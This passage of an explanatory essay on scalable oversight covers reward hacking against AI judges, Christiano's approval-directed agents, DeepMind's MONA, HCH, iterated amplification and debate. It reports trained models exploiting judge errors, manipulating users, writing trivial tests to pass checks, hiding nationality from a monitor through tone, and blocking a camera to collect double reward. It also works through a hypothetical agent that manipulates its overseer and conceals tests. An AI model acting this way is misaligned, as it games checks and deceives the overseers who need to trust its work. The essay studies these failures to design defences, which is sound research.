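To check whether the training recipe was too weak to teach mathematics, Wang repeated it with a gold reward, given only for correct answers. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). Under the 3-billion-parameter judge, its accuracy had gone from 0.61 to 0.59 as acceptance rose from 0.69 to 0.90, so the judge does seem to have prevented that model from improving. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained only 2.2 points from the gold reward (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judge. However, its accuracy fell to 0.25 under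 the judge and ended at 0.32 in the gold-reward runs. This suggests that the judge's errors did lower its accuracy, though there were only two gold-reward runs, and both were short.

A better judge helped. Under a judge with 7 billion parameters from the same family, acceptance of the small model's answers rose only from 0.47 to 0.58, and accuracy stayed at 0.33. Under the worst judge, accuracy fell to 0.02 while acceptance reached 1.00. But size did not reliably predict how well judges from different families held up, and training fooled some judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters far more than others. Wang used one task, small models, no KL penalty, and judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, so the exact rates probably won't carry over to frontier systems.

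### Exploiting errors and intending to deceive

The answers that fooled Wang's judges look like ordinary mistakes. Of 220 that Wang classified, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. One correctly worked out how many pictures each of three people had, then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Training had made the model more likely to make the kinds of mistake that the judges missed. The selection argument explains this without assuming that the model knew anything about the judge.

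To manipulate deliberately, the system would also have to represent what the overseer believes and choose an output because it leads the overseer to a false belief. The targeting in Williams and colleagues' study comes closer to this, since the model treated some users differently from others. But training had rewarded different replies to different descriptions of users, and a model can learn that pattern without planning to exploit anyone.

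Williams and colleagues also had one trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It quite often said it was willing to manipulate users, but almost always claimed to be acting for their benefit, and sometimes misread their situation to justify the reply that training had rewarded. This reasoning could be a plan or a rationalization of a habit. The researchers draw no firm conclusion, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

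Wen and colleagues tried to detect flawed programs using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on their own RLHF-trained model. That model might not have internally marked its wrong programs as deceptive, or the probe might simply have relied on the wrong signal. The bugs in the training setup make both explanations less certain.

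If training has only reinforced mistakes that the judge overlooks, correcting the judge and retraining should remove many of them. But a system that has learned to work out what the judge would miss could look for new errors that the judge would still miss after each correction.

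## Can an agent follow approval without trying to manipulate it?

An agent that maximizes the approval it receives has a reason to change the overseer's mind as well as to do good work. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a rule that could remove that reason. The agent estimates the rating R(a) that the overseer would give each possible action a "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)]. The expectation covers the agent's uncertainty about what rating the overseer would give.

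These ratings are mostly hypothetical, because the agent works from a prediction and the overseer may never look at the action. Christiano's most concrete version assumes a system that can answer questions in plain language. For each available action, the agent asks this system how good the overseer would rate it, from 0 to 1, if they understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide.

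The overseer rates the agent's actions rather than their results, so a chess agent built this way plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, even when a stronger player would see that they lose.

### Approval in advance and approval on the record

Suppose the agent evaluating the job-training program has two options. It can report all 200 subgroup tests. Or it can spend a month sending the overseer success stories about single parents, and then report only the striking result. The overseer would object to this campaign now, but would come to like it if the agent carried it out. With some invented ratings:

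| | The overseer as they are now | The overseer after the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Report all 200 tests | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Run the campaign, then report one test | 0.2 | 0.9 |

An agent that maximizes recorded approval compares the ratings it would end up with. Reporting all the tests would leave the overseer unchanged and earn 0.7, while the campaign would change the overseer and earn 0.9, so the agent runs the campaign. An approval-directed agent compares the ratings the overseer would give each option now, before any campaign. The overseer would give 0.7 to reporting all the tests and 0.2 to the campaign, so the agent reports all the tests, however well the campaign would work.

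People sometimes seek approval without trying to manipulate it. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), an essay by a critic of Christiano's later training schemes, gives the example of a man who greatly admires someone honest. He would love that person's approval, but the thought of winning it by a trick appalls him now, because he imagines what they would think of the trick. The essay offers this as a sign that a mind can work this way, but gives no plan for building one.

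This protection depends on the agent predicting the rating of an overseer whom its action has not affected. Christiano also described an agent that learns from ratings the overseer enters now and then, possibly after the action. This agent predicts what the overseer will say later, which can depend on what the agent does in the meantime. If it thinks it will run the campaign with probability p, it expects a rating of 0.7 − 0.3p for the full report and 0.2 + 0.7p for the campaign. The campaign has the higher expected rating once p exceeds 0.5, so an agent that expects to manipulate the overseer has a reason to do it. Defining approval as the unaffected overseer's verdict removes that reason, but ratings collected after a campaign are no longer examples of that verdict. Christiano thought the version that learns from examples was promising but would not have wanted to use it when the stakes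 were high.

### Advantages, and the limit on ability

Christiano argued that approval-direction avoids locking in early mistakes. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might never correct it, because correcting it would not serve that goal. An approval-directed agent would fix its reasoning, or switch to a better overseer, whenever its current overseer approved of the change. Its designers would not have to decide in advance what it should do in situations they had not foreseen.

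Christiano also expected its failures to be mild. If the overseer didn't care enough to study the proposed actions, the agent would do half-hearted work and somebody would soon notice. A badly specified goal, by contrast, could give the agent a motive to work against its users and hide the problem. Christiano's expectation seems too optimistic for agents that search hard for high ratings. When Wang trained a model against a flawed AI judge, approval rose sharply while accuracy fell. Christiano acknowledged that a failure could stay hidden if the overseer deliberately approved of concealing it, but a careless overseer could also approve the concealment by accident.

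The main drawback is that the agent's decisions are only as good as the weaker of the agent and the overseer, because an action has to look good to both. Christiano argues that using an agent still makes more sense than having the overseer do the work, because hypothetical ratings take little of the overseer's time. One person can oversee many agents, and each agent can predict what that person would say after more thought than any single decision would normally justify.

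The overseer can also rate small steps. In chess, they might judge which line of play the agent should examine next, rather than which move it should make. If the agent makes billions of such choices a second, and each is as good as the overseer's careful judgment, the whole system can play far better than the overseer. Finally, agents can help the overseer judge more capable agents, which leads toward HCH, the imagined person who consults copies of themselves.

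### Rating under uncertainty

An overseer who knows more than the agent can give ratings that make the agent reckless. In Christiano's example, an agent is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. It believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across.

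Christiano suggests two remedies and would probably use both. The overseer can judge the decision by what the agent knew, giving a high rating for crossing only if the agent knew the bridge was safe. The overseer can also make the ratings reflect how much is at stake. If a safe crossing gets 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has a higher one.

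The same problem could affect the job-training report. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the program does nothing, and the overseer, who knows the truth, gives full marks only to a report that states the truth without hedging. The agent would do best to say that the program does nothing and leave out its doubts. An idealized overseer who knows how everything turns out is therefore not necessarily better to learn from. To judge a decision, the overseer needs to know what the agent knows and which risks it considered.

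### Approval of internal steps

An approval-directed agent still has to work out what the overseer would approve of. If it runs a calculation because the result will help it predict ratings, it is pursuing a goal internally, even if it chooses its outward actions by whether the overseer would approve of them. Christiano proposed that the agent choose its calculations the same way, running each one because the overseer would approve of running it.

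He thought this might work better than maximizing approval of the final action. An agent maximizing approval of a report could draft 10,000 versions, predict the overseer's rating of each and send the one with the highest predicted rating. Much of that high rating would probably come from the overseer's errors. But an overseer who could judge the agent's reasoning might well reject the plan to write 10,000 drafts and pick the most persuasive.

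Taken literally, the rule would prevent the agent from ever starting, since working out whether the overseer would approve of a calculation takes another calculation. Christiano replied that the lowest-level steps can follow instructions or simple heuristics that someone chose for good reasons, as they do in a goal-directed program. A more serious objection is that overseers can misjudge a step of reasoning just as they can misjudge an action, so the rule may only move their errors to a lower level. Small steps are probably easier to judge, but there are far more of them, and each can look sensible even when the whole chain leads to a conclusion the overseer would reject.

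Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent agent of this kind without goal-directed behavior inside it. He doubted that selecting agents by their measured behavior would produce one, because an agent that wins approval in tests might not seek it elsewhere. Developers train current models in a broadly similar way, so this doubt applies to them too, though Christiano later became more optimistic about the approach.

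### Searching for a misleading description

If the present overseer judges an agent's plans, the agent gains nothing by changing the overseer, but it can still benefit from fooling them. Suppose a perfect simulation of the overseer sits in a room with a dial. The agent shows it a description of every possible plan, and the simulated overseer turns the dial to show how much it approves. Among enough descriptions, some will get the highest ratings because they confuse the overseer or persuade them of something false, even if the agent has no wish to deceive anyone.

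To make manipulation harder, the overseer can rate single actions instead of whole plans. A description of one short step leaves less room for a misleading argument than a description of the next year's work, and the overseer can see what happens before rating the next step. Designers can also give the overseer enough help to stay more capable than the process that proposes the actions. Both measures should make misleading descriptions rarer, but a long enough search could still find one that fools the overseer.

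*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* raises the more practical difficulty that no developer could hire enough people to evaluate all of an agent's plans. Even one person going about a normal day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and useful AI labor might require billions or trillions of evaluations. The agent would therefore need a learned model of the overseer, and its search for plans could exploit the model's errors as well as the overseer's. A faithful model would also lack the knowledge the overseer lacks, so it would have no good basis for rating a plan that depended on a physics concept the overseer had never learned.

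### What "at length" assumes

The phrase "considered it at length" describes an idealized judgment, even though the proposal looks like a way to follow actual approval. Christiano deliberately kept the idealization modest. He preferred that the overseer reflect for a few hours at their own desk under completely normal conditions, because very long reflection might change their values. He expected developers to introduce more powerful overseers gradually, with help from the systems they already had.

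Giving the overseer a few hours to think is a small idealization. Christiano's plain-language question includes a much larger one, that the overseer "understood the current situation". For the job-training report, the overseer would have to know about the 199 discarded tests. Without this clause, an agent could predict how a patient but uninformed overseer would judge the report, and hide the tests. The clause requires the agent to predict what the overseer would say about facts that the real overseer may never see, and nobody can check that prediction against a real rating without first showing the overseer those facts.

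### MONA

A modern version of the idea comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents by "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) on a task with several steps adjusts each step to increase the total

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. MONA instead adjusts each step to increase

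rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much that step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. In the campaign example, ordinary RL would reinforce a month of success stories if high approval followed. Under MONA, sending a story earns only what the overseer thinks of sending it.

MONA targets what the researchers call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score for undesired behavior through at least two steps that only work together. They proved that, when choosing a step, an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control current and all later situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current ones, including the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing the overseer for a later request, but it still gains by making the present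 step look better than it is. For instance, MONA can't fix sycophancy within a single reply.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary RL taught the model to write trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but didn't let the reward for the code influence how the model wrote tests. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on held-out, high-quality tests.

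In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. A second model, the monitor, penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but noted that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never flagged this. Changing the nationality on an application greatly reduced the model's accuracy, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

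The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. Ordinary RL still taught the model to hide these mentions, so the penalty can't have been the main cause of the concealment. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, which would have steered it towards subtler signals.

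The third environment was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera's view could push in two and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data for one version of this test, ordinary RL produced the hack 91.5% of the time, while MONA never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. However, the approval used to train MONA came from a perfect calculation of how useful each move was to an agent that behaved as intended, which no real overseer could supply. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, which also made hacking more likely. Even with a lot of noise, though, they could find a planning horizon that gave good performance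 without hacking.

### When the overseer sees the outcome

MONA works only if approval does not depend on the actual outcome of the agent's step. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by passing each loan summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and using the score of the resulting decision as the approval, instead of asking a model whether the summary looked good. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to influence the frozen copy. It again encoded nationality in the tone of the summary, and the copy used that information, with no sign that the overseer would notice.

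Outcomes can also influence approval less directly. An overseer might ask a prediction market how good the loan decisions based on a summary will be. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high score, and they would not need to mention that the method was forbidden. The overseer would trust the forecast and reward the hack. Help that improves the overseer's predictions can therefore make approval less safe, unless it also explains why the action is expected to succeed.

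The risk of manipulation complicates the case for considered judgment. Christiano listed hindsight among the resources a hypothetical overseer could use, and OpenAI responded to GPT-4o's sycophancy by promising to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Someone who sees how advice turned out can catch mistakes that looked reasonable beforehand. But if the agent can influence what that person sees or comes to want, judging in hindsight also rewards the agent for doing so. For future superhuman systems, Farquhar and colleagues would use approval given in advance and rely on scalable oversight to catch individual steps that mislead. Hindsight might well be worth the risk for a chatbot that answers one question and cannot affect how the user later judges the result.

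### The cost in performance

A MONA agent will not learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer cannot see its value in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be excellent. In 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on current systems, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They saw a possible exception where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable.

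The agent can still outperform its overseer in some ways. The researchers proved that a MONA agent will earn at least as much reward as an expert if approval accurately reflects how well that expert would do from the next step onward. At each step, the agent can choose a better action than the expert would have, provided the improvement is reflected in how well the expert would do afterwards. If approval were based on the best possible strategy, MONA would find that strategy, but an overseer who could give such approval would already know how to solve the task.

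Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, thinks MONA only partly recovers the performance lost through short-sighted goals. His alternative also optimizes one step at a time, but replaces the overseer's opinion with a prediction of the long-run reward under the agent's original goal. It is meant to make agents accept changes to their goals without performing worse. But apart from resisting those changes, it favors the same actions as the original goal, so it would also preserve any reward hack that goal encouraged.

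Real overseers will usually need a learned model to supply approval at the scale of training, and there is little evidence yet on how well MONA works with one. Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid world with a score from two simple classifiers, calculated as the estimated chance of intended behavior minus the estimated chance of hacking. The best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each setup once. An agent that rarely completes its task has little opportunity to hack it, so longer training could make this agent more useful, or it could teach the agent to block the camera.

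## Can idealized judgment be defined as many copies of a person consulting one another?

The verdict of an overseer who considers an action "at length" could depend on whether they think for an hour or a century, and whether they think alone or with help. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify this kind of deliberation exactly, two years before he proposed approval-directed agents. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines what is good, instead of a list of good things.

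### A simulated person with an unlimited computer

In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano describes a procedure that puts an emulation of a person in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and adopts whatever values it eventually settles on. The definition combines mathematical descriptions of one person's brain and a computer with unlimited time and memory. The simulated person can use the computer to make a pleasant place to live, create colleagues, and study ethics for as long as it takes. They can also work out what the real AI does. They eventually output a number, which the AI tries to maximize.

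The AI only needs to reason about this simulation, and nobody has to run it. A reader can similarly be fairly sure that the simulated person would not reward torture. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, the proposal was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

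Commenters doubted that the simulated person would stay reliable, since the person might grow bored or resentful, or put off the task forever. Christiano pointed out that the person's values could also change because they would soon realize they were hypothetical, and might revise their views about how much hypothetical people matter.

Another commenter imagined replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a code from which the data can be recovered only by searching every possibility. An unlimited computer could do that, so the definition would still pick out the same person and the same number. But a real AI could not break the code, so it could not learn from the definition that the person objects to torture. A definition can evidently be precise and still give almost no guidance to the system that has to follow it. Christiano had suggested that an AI unable to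 work such things out could ask people, but the commenter doubted that this would work.

### Many ordinary days

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", replaces the long simulated life with many ordinary days. Christiano first published the definition in 2016 and reposted it as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In the definition, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. When Hugh uses it, he in effect consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano wrote that this was, for now, the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though it had many problems.

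Suppose Hugh oversees the job-training agent. He has one day per question and the agent's complete 2,000-page logs. He wants to know whether the report is good evidence that the program helps single parents over forty. He can't read the logs in a day, so he asks the machine how many analyses they record. The copy who receives this question divides the logs into ten parts, asks a different copy to count the analyses in each part, adds up the counts, and answers "200". Hugh then asks whether 200 tests could easily produce such a striking result by chance, and another copy works out that they could. Hugh concludes that the report is weak evidence.

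Some sub-questions are about values. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches how a person might compare two designs for a transit system by asking about usefulness, cost and risks. The questions about cost eventually include how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, which depends partly on interest rates and partly on how much the person cares about the future. Hugh's values therefore shape the answer throughout the tree of copies, not only when he reads the results at the top.

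If everybody in the tree works for one day and asks ten questions, ten levels contain 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ people, who together do about 1.1 billion days of work, or roughly three million years. When a commenter proposed these numbers, Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus. Every copy starts the day as the same Hugh, so the tree would have to develop general relativity without any member spending more than a day on the mathematics.

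Starting afresh also protects Hugh's values from the drift that Christiano feared from very long reflection. But it rules out slow changes of mind, which some people consider the point of reflecting. Philosophers dispute whether there is a single right way to reflect. Another proposed ideal, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is what a person would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option and understood their own biases. *Epistemology of HCH* notes that this describes the judgment to aim for but not how to produce it, whereas HCH at least gives a structure to approximate.

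In the original version, now called weak HCH, each copy disappears after answering. Strong HCH lets Hugh keep a reference to a copy he has consulted, return to it with more questions, and pass the reference to others. For example, he could ask the copy who counted the analyses how many concerned single parents. Christiano's guess about general relativity assumed that copies could share references.

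### Versions that somebody could build

A definition may still be useful as a target even if nobody can run it. ARC, an alignment research organization Christiano founded, includes in its research plan a well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, "even a slow and impractical one".

Christiano also defined three versions of HCH that don't require perfect copies of a person. In the first, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. In max-HCH, a reinforcement learner gives the answer a person would rate highest after consulting the learner. In the market version, traders forecast what a person will say after consulting the market's forecasts.

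A predictor that consults itself in this way differs from a predictor of HCH, which would guess what the whole tree of perfect copies would conclude, perhaps without following any of the tree's steps. It might guess that the copies would judge a certain physical theory correct after three million years of work. The self-consulting predictor only forecasts what a real person would say after a day with the predictor's help. Christiano expected it to make worse predictions but to be easier to implement. A developer can check its forecasts by giving a person the predictor and a day to work, but nobody can collect examples of HCH's output.

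None of these versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or traders it uses, and Christiano suspected that only max-HCH would be as capable. But max-HCH searches for answers that a person will rate highly, so it can exploit that person's errors, as Wang's small model did with its AI judge. Help from the learner might make the person harder to fool, or the learner might use that help to fool them. Christiano thought that a more guarded person would make the system less capable but more likely to serve their interests, and left open whether a prudent person could avoid this trade-off.

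### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a training procedure called iterated amplification. A person, H, answers questions with help from several copies of a model, X, and X learns to give the same answers without H. The procedure runs four processes at once:

1. H receives a question, asks X a series of sub-questions and combines the replies into an answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns to imitate the way H chooses sub-questions and combines replies.
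3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to produce those answers directly.

At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H can answer alone. H can then use X's answers to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer next. If X ever gave the same answer as H-with-X to every question, it would satisfy the definition of HCH.

X may reach those answers differently, since training discards the tree of sub-questions and X may learn shortcuts that H never used. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore considers a version in which the person, helped by the model, also inspects the model periodically as it changes.

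Christiano and colleagues tried the procedure on five toy tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item would end up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items was repeated up to 63 times. To find the result of 40 shuffles, it could ask for the result of 20 and then of 20 more. The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is decent evidence that the training loop can work without an outside source of correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the questions in place of H, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split real questions.

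The choice of training questions matters too. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, which describes a forerunner of HCH, Christiano observed that almost all random questions are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that made sense. He proposed training the predictor on the kinds of question that people ask it while working on other questions.

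### More than one solution

*Implementing our considered judgment* also states the idea as an equation. Let J be a function that answers questions, and let R[J] be the answers a person would give after a few days of work with access to J. Then J reflects the person's considered judgment if

J = R[J],

so that further thought with J's help would leave every answer unchanged.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided J can answer at random. Randomness is needed because Hugh might, for example, always give the opposite of the machine's answer to a yes-or-no question. Then neither a fixed "yes" nor a fixed "no" satisfies the equation. But if the machine outputs "yes" half the time, Hugh also says "yes" half the time, and the equation holds.

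The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one solution. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer, then R[J] = J whatever J is. A machine that rates every report sound satisfies the definition, and so does one that rates every report worthless. The same problem can arise when Hugh has more sensible habits. Suppose he decides whether a report is sound by asking whether the agent is honest, and decides whether the agent is honest by asking whether its report is sound. Answering "yes" to both questions is consistent, and so is answering "no" to both.

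Some solutions could be harmful. Christiano imagined a "virus", an answer that leads anybody who reads it to give the same answer to whatever question they are working on. He thought this extreme case was unlikely because people can answer some questions directly. He found it more plausible if they search through huge numbers of possible answers or ask questions in circles. When a commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* raised similar cases, Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions if the queries are not well-founded. He said that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one on its own.

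Queries are well-founded if every chain of sub-questions must end. Numbering the questions can ensure this. A copy who receives a question numbered 5 may ask only questions numbered 4 or lower, and a copy who receives a question numbered 0 must answer alone. Hugh's unaided answers then determine the answers to questions numbered 1, which determine the answers to those numbered 2, and so on, so there is exactly one solution. Iterated amplification also starts from what the person can answer alone, which probably leads it towards this solution, though a model that copies imperfectly could arrive at different answers.

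However, somebody must now choose the starting number, and Hugh may reach a different verdict at 10 than at 5. A unique answer also isn't necessarily a better one. If Hugh still passes each question down unchanged, the tree returns the answer he would have given without it.

### Errors that spread through the tree

Suppose each person makes a mistake 1% of the time, and an answer is right only if the person and all ten of their helpers are right. A tree with three levels has 111 people, so its final answer is right with probability 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33%. With four levels, the chance is about 1 in 70,000.

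Checking can greatly reduce errors. If three copies answer each sub-question and the majority wins, even a ten-level tree will be wrong less than 3% of the time, as long as the copies' mistakes are independent. *Implementing our considered judgment* compares the problem to computing with unreliable parts, where success depends mainly on whether a correction step removes more errors than it introduces. Christiano's intuition was that careful people could remove errors faster than they introduced them.

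But the three copies of Hugh are not independent. If Hugh misunderstands p-values, all his copies do too, and the majority will confirm the mistake. He could ask the copies to use different methods or look for flaws in one another's work, but this only helps with mistakes he can recognize. Debate between two AI systems is another way to search a large tree of arguments for flaws, and its designers hope it would reach the same answers as consultation among copies.

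Persuasive errors are more worrying than random ones. A copy deep in the tree might come across a bad argument that seems so important that he sends it up instead of the answer he was asked for. The copy above him thinks the same way, so he may pass it on too. In a tree of a billion people, the arguments that reach the top have been repeatedly selected for persuasiveness, even though every copy was trying to help. Christiano proposed examining the reasoning in more detail than any real institution could manage, and insisting on well-founded queries if that failed.

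### Questions that do not split

HCH is most convincing on tasks like counting the analyses in a log, where each part can be understood on its own and anyone can add up the results. But choosing a good research question, or noticing that a whole approach is misguided, may require one person to keep most of the problem in mind at once.

Critics compare HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and expect it to fail as real ones do. Christiano and colleagues reply that copies trained only to solve the problem they are given have no careers to protect and no conflicting preferences. The copies also don't have to work together efficiently, because if ten of them do even 10% better than one, the next model can learn from the improvement. Human organizations outperform individuals in many fields despite their politics.

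The critics answer that most bureaucrats mean well too. They think organizations struggle mainly because good ways to divide a problem are scarce, and because people without expertise can't tell whose work is good. If Hugh can't distinguish a real statistician from an impressive fraud, asking another Hugh won't help. Supporters respond that HCH could devote more than 99% of its effort to checking, with rival teams criticizing one another as scientists do. This would catch many ordinary mistakes, but Hugh would still have to decide which critic is right. The objection seems strongest where judging an answer takes nearly as much expertise as producing it.

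Shared values can also be a problem. *Epistemology of HCH* describes an argument that a truly altruistic Hugh might ignore the question and answer a more important one. Asked about the job-training report, he might return a cure for a type of cancer, which could well be the best use of three million years of work but isn't a judgment about the report.

HCH also depends on who Hugh is. Christiano admitted that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. He thought an adult might be past some threshold, because an adult knows to ask how to approach a question and has time to use the answer. If no such threshold exists, the child's failure suggests that adults would fail too. Even then, Christiano expected adults' considered judgment to be much wiser than their present views.

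Ought, a research organization, tested the idea on people. In one experiment, participants evaluated claims about movie reviews while seeing only one step of an argument. In another, people took turns working on a programming puzzle for a few minutes each, leaving notes in a shared document for the next person. According to one participant, people spent most of their time catching up or repeating earlier work. Eventually somebody, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

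The toy experiments on iterated amplification had gone much better, but in those the researchers had specified how to split each problem, while Ought's participants had to work that out themselves. Still, the relay was a harsh test of HCH, because participants inherited a half-finished problem instead of a separate sub-question, and couldn't send parts of it to helpers and wait for the answers. The puzzles were also small enough for one good programmer to solve in a few minutes, so dividing the work could not help much.

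## Does optimal play in a debate define what an ideal judge would conclude?

In HCH, the person at the top of the tree has to rely on the answers the copies below provide. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) keeps the huge tree of arguments but replaces the helpful copies with two AI systems that compete to convince a judge. The judge follows only one path through the tree, which the competitors choose.

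### How the game works

The two systems, usually called Alice and Bob, see the same question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the side that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so neither gains by covering for the other. A developer would train a model by having it debate a copy of itself. After training, the developer can use the model's opening answer without holding a debate.

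Irving and colleagues hope training will bring the debaters close to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. They also hope that in every such equilibrium both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say only experiments can settle whether that claim holds in a particular setting.

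Alice and Bob could play this game over the job-training agent's 2,000-page log. Alice claims that the log records one analysis. She must then give a count for each half, and she says there is one in the first thousand pages and none in the second. The judge checks that the counts add up. Bob picks a half where the count is wrong, Alice splits it again, and after 11 rounds they reach a single page that Alice has miscounted. The judge has to read only that page, whereas Hugh's copies had to read the entire log between them. The judge finds an analysis that Alice left out and rules for Bob. If Alice had given the right total and the right count for every part, Bob would have had no wrong count to pick.

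One path through the possible arguments is informative only if each side has chosen its best line of argument. Irving and colleagues therefore don't let debaters change their minds. In their holiday example, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob counters with Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she should lose, because she has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska.

### What the theorem proves

The theory borrows its terms from the study of how hard problems are for computers. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time and outputs yes or no. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win on question q exactly when

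∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers makes the judge say yes whatever Bob replies. Each extra round adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially too, these formulas cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues concluded that for any problem in PSPACE, somebody can choose a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

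PSPACE includes problems far too large for the judge to solve alone, such as counting the primes of up to n binary digits, of which there are exponentially many. Alice and Bob can repeatedly halve the range, as they did with the log, until the judge has only one number to test. Iterated amplification uses recursion of polynomial depth, which also covers PSPACE, so in theory it should be about as powerful as debate. In practice, debate has the advantage that Bob looks for the right sub-question, so no human has to think of it.

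A debate of fixed length also avoids the problem of multiple solutions that Christiano found in his equation for considered judgment. If the set of possible statements is finite, this zero-sum game has exactly one value, which is Alice's chance of winning when both sides play as well as possible.

However, the judge in the theorem is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem. The theorem shows that a judge's lack of time need not limit what debate can decide. It doesn't show that people are good enough judges, and Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies.

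### A computation that consults people

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell say that methods like debate should aim for the answer a person would give if they had no biases, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. This ideal is much like coherent extrapolated volition. Philosophers call it reflective equilibrium, which is unrelated to Nash equilibrium. Irving and Askell doubt that reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people.

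Later theory uses a target that is easier to state. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) sets out the usual model, in which a machine M follows instructions in ordinary language and can consult an oracle O. The oracle returns a person's verdict on any question small enough to judge directly. The correct answer to a question x is defined as M^O(x), the output of M when it has access to O.

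For the job-training report, M could count the analyses much as Hugh's copies did, by asking a person about each page of the log. Nobody would pay for 2,000 human verdicts on every report. But M's output is still well defined if nobody runs it, and a debate is meant to find that output with very few human verdicts.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that these theories treat human judgments as defining what is correct. M therefore idealizes only how the judgments are combined, by removing errors from fatigue or losing track. Each small judgment is still a person's actual verdict. If people consistently fail to see that a chart of subgroup averages is an analysis, M will undercount analyses, and a perfect debate will produce the same undercount because it is designed to reproduce M's output.

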